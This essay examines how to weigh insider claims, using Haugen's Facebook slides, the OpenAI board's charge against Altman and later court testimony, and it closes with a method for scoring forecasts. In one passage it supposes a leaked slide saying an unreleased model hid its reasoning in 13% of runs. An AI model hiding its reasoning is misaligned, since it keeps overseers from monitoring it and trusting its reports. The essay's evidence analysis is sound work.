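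The comments also show how much signers of the same letter can disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he saw without a negotiated slowdown soon. In his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi concluded that many employees expected automated research to speed up soon and were "terrified". The comments support the first claim well, but the second only for some employees.

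Jacob Coxon signed the letter six weeks before he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who backed him in September, had also signed it. So had Pachocki, whose proposal in November came two days before the Axios report. Anyone who counts the letter, the resignation, the replies and the proposal as four separate warnings is counting some of the same people twice. Some of Mills's unnamed sources may have signed the letter too, and she could help readers by reporting how many did.

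## Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave outsiders internal research to read. Even a letter with 1,386 signatures can leave them with nothing to check. Haugen became famous for what she disclosed about Instagram's effect on teenage girls, but she had not worked on that subject and knew about it mostly from reading, so her case tests how far documents can replace trust in the person who leaks them.

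### From the message board to the Senate

Haugen was a product manager at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before joining Facebook in 2019. There she worked on civic misinformation and then counterespionage. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the official record of her testimony, she decided that Facebook needed outside help when it broke up its Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election.

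Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents. She wanted enough that "no one can question that this is real" (Snopes, 2021). Her rank mattered little to her access, because many of the files were on platforms open to all employees, according to *Whistleblower to Senate*.

Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, the US securities regulator. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* lists their subjects, which include hate speech, human trafficking and teenagers' mental health. All the complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors. Documents are good evidence for that charge, because a lawyer can compare an internal study with a public statement without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

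She also gave the files to the Wall Street Journal, whose series, the Facebook Files, began in September 2021. Readers argued about the documents for about three weeks before she revealed her name on 3 October. She testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Later that month a consortium of news organisations began publishing stories based on redacted copies that her lawyers had given to Congress.

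### One in three teenage girls

The best-known claim came from *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), which quoted a 2019 slide by Facebook's researchers: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide summarised a survey of 22,410 Instagram users, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a guide to the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay. In notes it later added to the slides, Facebook explained that each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about whether they had had a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes was then asked more about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no effect. So only girls who had reported a body image problem could say that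 Instagram had worsened it, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered questions on the subject.

Facebook's head of research published the other answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Among these girls, 22% said Instagram had made them feel better about their bodies and 45.5% said it had made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it had made them feel worse. The sample of 150 was not random. Even if it had been, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 40%.

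Raychoudhury was right that the figure did not apply to all teenage girls. If 60% of them had body image problems, one in three of those would be about 20% of all girls. Her complaint that the Journal had not made this explicit was less fair, because its reporters had written that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues". But a reader could easily miss that phrase, and the headline called Instagram "toxic for teen girls" without qualification.

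Their article also quoted a March 2020 presentation in which 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. This is probably the first finding again, because the March 2020 study seems to be one that Fairplay describes as a focus group of 15 people, with diaries and interviews, which is too small to produce such a percentage. If so, the article's two most striking figures rest on the same few dozen answers.

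### How a percentage lost its condition

Figures about suicide changed more as people repeated them. In October 2019 Facebook's researchers presented a "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". According to *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022), they had held focus groups with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles, made follow-up calls to eight of them, and surveyed 1,221 American and 1,282 British users online. One slide reported that 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced a wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

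Facebook pointed out that these percentages excluded teenagers who reported none of the listed troubles and those who said none of their troubles had started on Instagram. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16 said their suicidal thoughts had started on Instagram. Facebook called this about 1%, but it is closer to 0.6%. Wells and colleagues had mentioned the first exclusion but not the second. Fairplay mentioned neither and wrote only of 13% of UK teens and 6% of US teens.

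Haugen's side made a similar mistake with the other survey. According to CBS News, her complaint to the SEC stated that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. But Raychoudhury reported that, among girls who struggled with such thoughts, 38% said Instagram helped and 49% said it had no effect. The remaining 13% must be the figure in the complaint, so it applied only to girls who already had the thoughts. Fewer than 200 people of any age or sex answered the follow-up questions on this subject, so 13.5% would be at most 27 girls. At the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar repeated the figure as "more than 13 percent of teen girls".

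The slide and its percentage were genuine. The error came from dropping a condition that the people who wrote the slide could expect their colleagues to know.

### Facebook's rebuttal and the larger studies

On 29 September 2021 Facebook published the two slide decks with a comment on almost every slide. It objected mainly that the researchers had asked people what they thought Instagram did to them, and that such answers can't establish what it actually did. The objection was sound, because someone who is already unhappy may blame an app that has no effect or praise one that is making things worse.

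Facebook did not apply this rule to its own claims. Raychoudhury wrote that the disputed slide showed that "Instagram helps many teens who are struggling", because on 11 of 12 issues more girls reported improvement than harm. Those answers came from the same survey, which had small groups and could not show cause.

Facebook had also chosen which studies to defend. The Journal responded by publishing six slide decks, Gizmodo reported, and some of the studies Facebook hadn't defended had much larger samples. In February 2021, according to Fairplay, Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. The survey found that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. This figure isn't open to the complaint about tiny samples, but it still relies on self-reports.

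The best evidence about cause came from a Facebook trial in which hiding the number of "likes" on posts reduced negative comparison with others by about 2%. Wells and colleagues reported that, according to a slide shown to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, overall well-being did not change. This result gave little help to critics who wanted proof of serious harm. It was also awkward for Facebook, which introduced the option to hide likes anyway after executives argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

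### What the documents prove

| Statement | Support in the documents |
|---|---|
| Facebook's researchers told colleagues that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls | Proved, since Facebook released the slide |
| Top executives knew of the research | Strong, since a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it |
| About a third of girls with body image problems thought Instagram made them worse | True of fewer than 150 girls, and uncertain beyond them |
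| 13.5% of all teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened suicidal thoughts | None, since the figure applies to a small subgroup |
| Instagram harms teenage girls' mental health | An interpretation, which surveys of opinion cannot settle |
| Facebook consistently chose profit over safety | An interpretation of many decisions, with some examples |

The documents provide their strongest evidence on what the company disclosed. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research he had seen found that social apps could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the internal studies. Facebook sent a six-page reply that included none of them and called its research proprietary. A company can publish weak studies with caveats, so their weakness is a poor reason to withhold them from legislators who ask for them.

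The slides, though authentic, also contain plain mistakes. In its notes, Facebook identified a chart that doesn't support its subtitle and another with the labels for self-harm and suicide swapped. Facebook had a motive to find fault, but Fitton and colleagues, who did not work for the company, also found clear limitations, including missing descriptions of procedure and charts that merged two questions without explaining how.

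### Why her standing mattered less

After the hearing, Facebook's policy communications director, Lena Pietsch, attacked Haugen's credentials, saying that she had worked at the company for less than two years, had managed nobody, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. These points were accurate. For example, when Haugen was asked whether Facebook kept data from deleted children's accounts, she gave her understanding and added that she had not worked on it.

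How a speaker knows something matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word for it. Haugen testified that 5% to 6% of 14-year-olds admitted to a pattern of use that Facebook called problematic, and that the true share of addicts was probably far higher. The 5% to 6% figure came from a study that others could read, but the higher share was her own inference, and Pietsch's criticism has some force there.

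The objection that Haugen worked at Facebook only briefly doesn't weaken the slides as evidence. Fewer than 150 girls answered the body image questions, however long she had worked there. She could have forged a slide, but Facebook is very unlikely to have published a forgery under its own name with explanatory notes. Its release of the slides settled that they were authentic, and the argument moved on to samples and wording, which any statistician could assess.

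Readers still had to trust the researchers who had made the slides. They had seen the data, and they were writing for colleagues before any scandal. They also had little to gain from bad news. One former researcher told the Journal, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." But researchers who want busy product teams to act may write dramatic headlines, and Raychoudhury said that internal slides deliberately highlighted the worst results.

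Readers also depended on whoever selected the files. Suppose a company with a harmless product runs 200 studies and 5% of them find harm by chance. A leaker could then publish ten alarming reports, all of them genuine. Copying tens of thousands of documents reduces this problem only if someone neutral can also read the documents that never reach a newspaper.

### What became of her claims

The SEC told 60 Minutes that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists, so readers can infer little about the complaints from its silence. Two more complaints, on climate change and covid-19 misinformation, followed in February 2022, according to Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower’s New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags*.

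States pursued the claims about young people. Facebook had already paused its planned Instagram for children in September 2021, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*. In November, state attorneys began investigating whether the company, by then called Meta, had knowingly failed to address harm to young users. In October 2023, 33 states sued it in federal court, accusing it of encouraging compulsive use by children and misleading the public about the risks. The leaked slides bear directly on the accusation of misleading the public, because they record what the company's researchers told one another. The accusation about compulsive use also needs evidence of Instagram's effects on users.

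Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers. The psychologist Brown (2021), writing in *Facebook has known for a year and a half* days after the Journal's article, took the internal findings as showing harm to girls and noted that people were comparing Facebook to the tobacco companies. Haugen and several senators made the same comparison. The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) concluded that the research did not support a picture of social media as tobacco "with a 'Like' button", because its effects seemed to depend heavily on the user. The comparison is more convincing about secrecy than about harm. Tobacco companies and Facebook both withheld evidence, but tobacco certainly caused cancer, whereas Facebook's evidence was weak and scientists still dispute the effect.

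### What an AI insider would have to release

Once outsiders have the documents, they can ask what a text means instead of whom to believe. That question can be hard too, as the lost conditions show. Suppose an insider leaked a slide stating that an unreleased model hid its reasoning in 13% of runs. The company might have made 10,000 runs, examined only the 200 that looked suspicious, and found hidden reasoning in 26 of them. The 13% would then apply only to those 200. The share of all runs would be at least 0.26%, but the exact figure would be unknown because nobody had examined the other 9,800.

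A model's behaviour is also harder to establish from documents than a survey's results. Anyone can survey teenagers about Instagram and compare the answers with Facebook's, but outsiders can't run their own tests on an unreleased model. A leaked transcript therefore needs to come with the model's version, the instructions it was given, and the number of attempts that ended differently.

Few AI insiders have released anything comparable to Haugen's files. The clearest examples are Meta's 200-page chatbot policy and OpenAI's exit agreements. These documents quickly settled whether the rules existed, but they concerned company conduct, not what a model could do. If a company closes sensitive projects to most of its staff, someone in Haugen's position, working on another subject, might never find the relevant files.

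Publishing the full record of an AI system's biological weapons test would also be dangerous. An insider could give the record to a regulator and publish only the sample sizes, the pass mark and the dates, though outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the rest.

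## The OpenAI board's charge against Sam Altman and what litigation later showed

When OpenAI's directors accused their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they published no evidence, whereas Frances Haugen's readers could look at Facebook's slides. The directors had far more authority than Haugen, and their charge concerned how Altman had dealt with them personally, yet most of the company's staff turned against them within days. Some of their evidence became public almost two years later because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had sued the company.

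### A charge without examples

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's governing non-profit announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. It attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process", which had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors said this had hindered their work and that they no longer had confidence in him.

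Those words could describe anything from a few forgotten briefings to years of deceit. The announcement gave no example, date or document. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what Altman had not been candid about, a company spokesperson did not immediately respond.

Four people had made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They appeared to be strong witnesses because Altman answered to them and the independent directors, who owned no shares in OpenAI, had no obvious financial motive. But readers could not tell whether the four had caught Altman in a false statement themselves or heard about one from somebody else.

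The independent directors' lack of shares also made it harder for them to convince the people whose support they most needed. If the firing wrecked the company, employees and investors would lose a great deal of money, but these directors would lose none. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024).

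### Five days in November

The board had also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman, and said he would stay at the company. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, then director of research.

On Sunday, talks about bringing Altman back broke down, and the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three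 days earlier. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return as chief executive, with a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

With no official reason, people came up with their own, including a rumoured research breakthrough called Q*. Many also took the directors' silence as a sign that they had no case against Altman. But lawyers often advise boards to keep quiet, and directors may want to protect a source, so their silence was weak evidence, as it is when former employees are bound by a non-disparagement agreement.

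The directors had evidence for their charge in a 52-page memo about Altman. Most of it had come from Murati, whom they had just put in charge of the company. Publishing the memo would have exposed her as a source, which may be why they didn't, though that is an inference.

The employees' letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but it is weaker evidence about whether he misled the board than its length suggests. Employees who were about to sell their shares and had seen no evidence against him had reason to sign either way. If 90% of them would sign when the charge was false and 80% when it was true, the letter would lower a 50% estimate that the charge was true only to 47%.

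### What OpenAI published from the WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned an investigation into Altman's firing. Two board members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

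WilmerHale found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

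WilmerHale's conclusion that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" means that the directors had given their reasons honestly, not that their reasons were right. Its finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal could mean that the conduct was innocent or that it was bad but forgivable. That finding doesn't rule out that he lied to the board, because directors have wide discretion over whether to dismiss someone for lying. The summary leaves unclear what standard the lawyers used and whether Altman had ever told the directors something he knew to be untrue.

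OpenAI has never published the interviews, the documents or any example of what the directors thought Altman had concealed. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the company had withheld the investigators' report. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings but no written report, so it is unclear whether the findings were ever written down.

Secrecy of this kind is normal. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, an adviser to corporate boards said that boards like such reviews because legal privilege protects the findings, and that publishing them generally isn't in a company's interest. The decision not to publish is therefore weak evidence that the findings were damaging. The summary is also weak evidence that they weren't, because the people who released it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

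In a joint statement after the review, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The investigators had therefore heard a charge of deception. The word "deception" does not appear in the summary, and the investigators may have rejected the charge, accepted it but thought it forgivable, or left it unresolved.

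### Toner's examples

In May 2024, six months after the firing, Toner gave examples on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, and of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked.

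As a director, she was better placed to know the truth of some of these claims than others. She would know whether anyone had told her about a product launch, unless she missed or forgot a message. She would know what Altman told the board about safety processes, but she would need company records or someone inside the company to know that it was inaccurate. She could know about the alleged lies to other directors only from those directors. The first two examples concern things Altman failed to mention, which fits "not consistently candid" better than "lying".

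Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied that he was disappointed that Toner was revisiting these issues, and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that the old board had not acted over safety. He did not address her examples, which are compatible with that finding. Directors can stop trusting an executive because he misinforms them about safety checks, even if they don't believe any product is dangerous.

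### What a lawsuit can force into the open

By then Musk had sued, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer later told jurors that they "stole a charity". The complaint was about money and the non-profit's mission, but the case let his lawyers ask about the firing.

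The evidence came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Much of the questioning happens in depositions, where lawyers for every party can question a witness before the trial while a reporter records each word. Lying deliberately under oath can be a crime, and if a witness changes the story at trial, the other side can read out the earlier version. People who expect a lawsuit must also preserve relevant messages, and a court can punish them for destroying any.

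An oath mainly discourages lies. Cross-examination can also uncover honest mistakes, because the opposing lawyer can keep asking how the witness knows. The first row of the table describes the employee whose accusation about shortened safety tests raised a listener's estimate from 10% to 31%. If the accusation were true, the employee would make it with probability 0.6. The other rows change the invented chances of a lie and of an honest mistake.

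| Form of the accusation | Chance of a lie | Chance of an honest mistake | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to a reporter | 5% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Statement under oath | 1% | 10% | 5.5 | 38% |
| Under oath, and the witness saw the event | 1% | 2% | 20 | 69% |
| Under oath, and the witness only heard about it | 1% | 20% | 2.9 | 24% |

The oath alone adds seven percentage points. Learning how the witness knew about the events matters far more, and it can make an accusation look weaker than it did in the newspaper.

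Old messages help in a different way, because someone writing to a colleague in 2022 could not shape the message to suit a trial in 2026. But the writer may have been joking, angry or wrong, and a reader needs the rest of the conversation to tell.

### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025, lawyers for Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft questioned Sutskever for most of a day. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is an online copy of the pages that became public.

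Sutskever testified that he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when they asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had probably come from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He withheld the memo from Altman for fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear", and he sent it to the directors by a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. A copy survived, and Musk's lawyers made it Exhibit 19.

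The directors of November 2023 therefore knew of much more than they published. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo, she asked where each item had come from and hardly touched on whether Altman was honest.

Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. The memo stated that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also alleged that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from Stripe, a payments company. Sutskever had heard that from Murati too, and he explained that he had not asked Brockman about it by saying "it didn't occur to me". A section saying that Altman had played Murati off against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic,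 also relied on Murati's word.

One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the joint safety board through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models. The dispute involved GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in the month of the firing. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did.

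Sutskever did not withdraw the charge. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", which is how the inspector general's office treated the Ukraine complaint in 2019. In the memo, he had recommended that the directors speak to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether the directors had done so. WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry, so the investigation that might have turned the memo into strong evidence apparently never took place.

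Parts of the memo deserve more credit than this. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he knew first-hand what Altman had promised him. Whether the conflict amounted to lying is partly a matter of interpretation, because a manager who dislikes quarrels may tell each side what it wants to hear. Pachocki resigned within hours of Altman's firing, so he evidently drew a different conclusion about Altman. The memo also contained text messages between Altman and Brockman, which are evidence of what the two men wrote, whoever supplied them, although Murati had apparently chosen which ones to pass on.

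Murati worked directly with Altman, knew firsthand what he had told her, and had written a review of him that the memo included. But if she had misjudged him, many of the memo's examples would be wrong for the same reason, and more examples from her would not strengthen the case.

The four directors' accounts therefore provide less evidence than those of four independent witnesses would. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board's decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Many of Sutskever's examples came from Murati. Toner's own observations, such as the lack of notice about ChatGPT, provide independent support, but for a milder charge than the memo's.

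### What the witnesses had at stake

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had reached his conclusion long before he compiled the memo, so he was probably looking for examples that supported it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he spent the year collecting evidence. The deposition better supports the view that he spent it considering Altman's removal, since he compiled the memo only when the directors asked and got most of the material from one colleague.

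By the time he testified, he had conflicting interests. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Standing by an accusation against its chief executive went against those interests, which makes the accusation more believable. But he also runs a competing AI company, which would gain from OpenAI's troubles. His admission that he had not checked his facts helped OpenAI, so a sceptic could discount it a little, but it was also embarrassing and would have been easy to disprove if false. His testimony about why he left OpenAI matched his resignation post. He said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company.

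OpenAI's lawyer also suggested a motive for Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether to remove her from the board, and at one point supported doing so. He also testified that on the weekend after Altman was fired, the board and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know who had proposed it. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he was "very unhappy" about the idea. The talks ended quickly.

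A director who was fighting for her seat had a personal reason to want Altman gone, so a listener should give a little less weight to her judgement of his character. Her motives matter less to the credibility of her examples, because OpenAI could have rebutted them by producing an email announcing ChatGPT to the board or a disclosure of who owned the fund.

### What the trial heard

The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Toner testified by video that the directors fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. On 11 May Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo, and said he had later backtracked and signed the letter supporting Altman's return. He was not retracting the memo when he signed. According to his deposition, executives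 had warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and he wanted to prevent that.

The Miami Herald reported that other witnesses also described Altman as a liar. Altman confirmed in his own testimony that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI. A small stake held through a fund is arguably not equity in the sense senators had in mind, but a fully candid answer would have mentioned it.

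Discovery had also produced executives' private records. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) lists Brockman's personal work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, in which the two appeared to be working against their mutual competitor. A journal is close to ideal evidence of what its author was thinking that day, because he had no audience to persuade, but it is much weaker evidence of what he later decided. The messages with Zuckerberg came from the side of Musk, the plaintiff, who risked having his own records disclosed when he sued.

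On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a competing business. An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open.

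Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He was right that the jury had not ruled on his accusations, but he also wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt them. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on Musk's motives either.

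The verdict that Musk missed a deadline is almost no evidence for or against the board's November 2023 charge, because that verdict was about equally likely whether or not Altman had misled his directors.

### Earlier claims beside the later evidence

The table compares claims about OpenAI with WilmerHale's summary, the released part of Sutskever's deposition and press reports of the trial. It also uses one public statement made outside the case by Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator.

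| Earlier claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The directors had grounds that they did not publish (implied by the board, November 2023) | The 52-page memo | Confirmed |
| They had followed "a deliberative review process" (the board, November 2023) | WilmerHale found no full inquiry, and Sutskever called the process rushed | Contradicted |
| Toner told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission (employees' letter, November 2023) | Sutskever remembered the remark | Confirmed |
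| OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger (unnamed sources, November 2023) | Sutskever was on the call | Confirmed |
| Altman left Y Combinator because of similar behaviour (the memo, 2023) | Sutskever had not checked, and Graham said in 2024 that Y Combinator had only asked Altman to choose between two jobs | Contradicted |
| Altman had no equity in OpenAI (Altman, May 2023) | He confirmed an indirect interest | Corrected |
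| Altman lied to directors to get Toner off the board (Toner, May 2024) | Sutskever had discussed her removal with him, but mentioned no lie | Partly confirmed |
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's release (Toner, May 2024) | Not addressed in WilmerHale's summary or Sutskever's released testimony | Untouched |
| Musk had accepted that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm (OpenAI's founders, 2024) | Musk testified that he had supported one | Confirmed |

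Graham has long been an ally of Altman's, so his denial doesn't settle what happened at Y Combinator. But he was there, while the memo's account had passed through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever before the directors read it.

The table leaves out the board's accusation itself because no single label fits it. Toner and Sutskever stood by it under oath, which counts in its favour. Some of the best-known examples turned out to be second-hand, and OpenAI has never published a detailed answer to the others. The claims that held up best were about particular meetings and conversations, which someone present could confirm. Nine claims picked for their prominence are too few to support a general rule.

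Murati's role became known later. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the WilmerHale review was ending, discussed a press report that she had told the board about Altman's behaviour and had described it in a memo to him. The report was right at least that her complaints had reached the directors, since much of Sutskever's memo consisted of them.

### What a rival's lawsuit leaves out

Musk had launched his own AI company in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued to hurt a competitor. That rivalry is a good reason to distrust his account of OpenAI, but it casts little doubt on the memo, which Sutskever wrote before the lawsuit and confirmed under oath. Musk's motive did affect which questions his lawyers asked. They wanted to show that Altman couldn't be trusted with a charity, so they had little reason to find out how OpenAI tested its models.

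Lawyers also choose what the public sees. The online copy of Sutskever's deposition contains about 30 of the transcript's more than 350 pages. In one passage, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks why the board gave in and reinstated Altman, but the excerpt breaks off before the answer. Eddy complained that Musk's side had given Sutskever exhibits with highlighted passages, while the other lawyers received clean copies. Sutskever had also written a similar memo about Brockman. His lawyers had a copy but had not handed it over, and they argued with Molo about whether Musk's side had asked for it.

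Still, opposing lawyers bring out a more balanced set of facts than a single leaker does. Molo drew out the accusation of lying, and Eddy drew out the admission that Sutskever had not checked it. If Musk's lawyers had been the only ones asking questions, the public would probably have read the accusation without the admission.

Witnesses can also withhold information. Sutskever followed his lawyer's instruction not to reveal the value of his OpenAI stake, although Molo argued that the figure bore directly on his bias. His lawyer also objected that the memo's examples were "granular details" with little relevance to the lawsuit. She had a point legally, but an outsider would need those details to judge the board's charge.

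OpenAI's (2025) motion to decide Musk's lawsuit without a trial raised issues such as whether he had the right to sue, whether a charitable trust existed and whether he had sued too late. None of these required the court to decide whether a model was safe. The verdict settled little even about the dispute itself, because it was a ruling on a deadline, which the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* called "a statement about timing, not purpose".

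GPT-4 Turbo was the closest the released deposition came to discussing an unreleased model. Sutskever couldn't say whether it had gone through the safety board before its launch, or which outcome Altman had wanted. Someone with the board's minutes and Kwon's messages to Altman could probably answer both questions in an afternoon, but a lawyer trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity didn't need the answers.

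## Checking insider claims against what came out later

Evidence gathered for other purposes in Elon Musk's lawsuit also helped check some of the accusations against Sam Altman. Outsiders can check claims about unreleased models deliberately, because companies eventually release many of these models, publish reports on accidents and sometimes retract denials. A record of how past claims turned out can't settle a new one, but it helps a listener estimate the probabilities to use in Bayes' rule.

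### How to score a claim

1. Write down the speaker's exact words, the date and how the speaker claimed to know. Otherwise people tend to remember the claim as closer to what happened than it was.
2. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
3. Before looking at the outcome, decide what would confirm each part, what would refute it, and by when.
4. Find the record, such as a release with test results, an incident report, a court document or a correction. Check that it concerns the same version of the model.
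5. Grade each part right or wrong, disputed if the evidence conflicts, or open if the deadline hasn't passed. Count claims that no event could refute separately, as too vague.

Suppose a forecaster makes two exact predictions, both right, and 20 vague ones. A score of two out of two would overstate the record and two out of 22 would understate it, so a fair summary is "two right, none wrong, 20 too vague to judge". Words like "could" and "plausible" usually make a forecast too vague, because the speaker can say afterwards that the event *could* have happened.

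It is better if the insider gives a probability. A common penalty for a forecast is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way, so you can't judge a forecaster by a single one.

### Claims that never get a score

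People mostly check the claims they remember. Suppose insiders make 100 claims, of which 40 are right, and people later remember 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Checking only the remembered claims would suggest that insiders are right 67% of the time. If embarrassing mistakes are easier to remember, insiders will instead look less accurate than they are. To avoid these errors, someone would have to record claims as insiders make them and check all of them later.

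Claims about models that companies never release are harder to check. In late September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Outsiders therefore can't compare insiders' claims about it with a public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that is a different model, and its behavior is only weak evidence of how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

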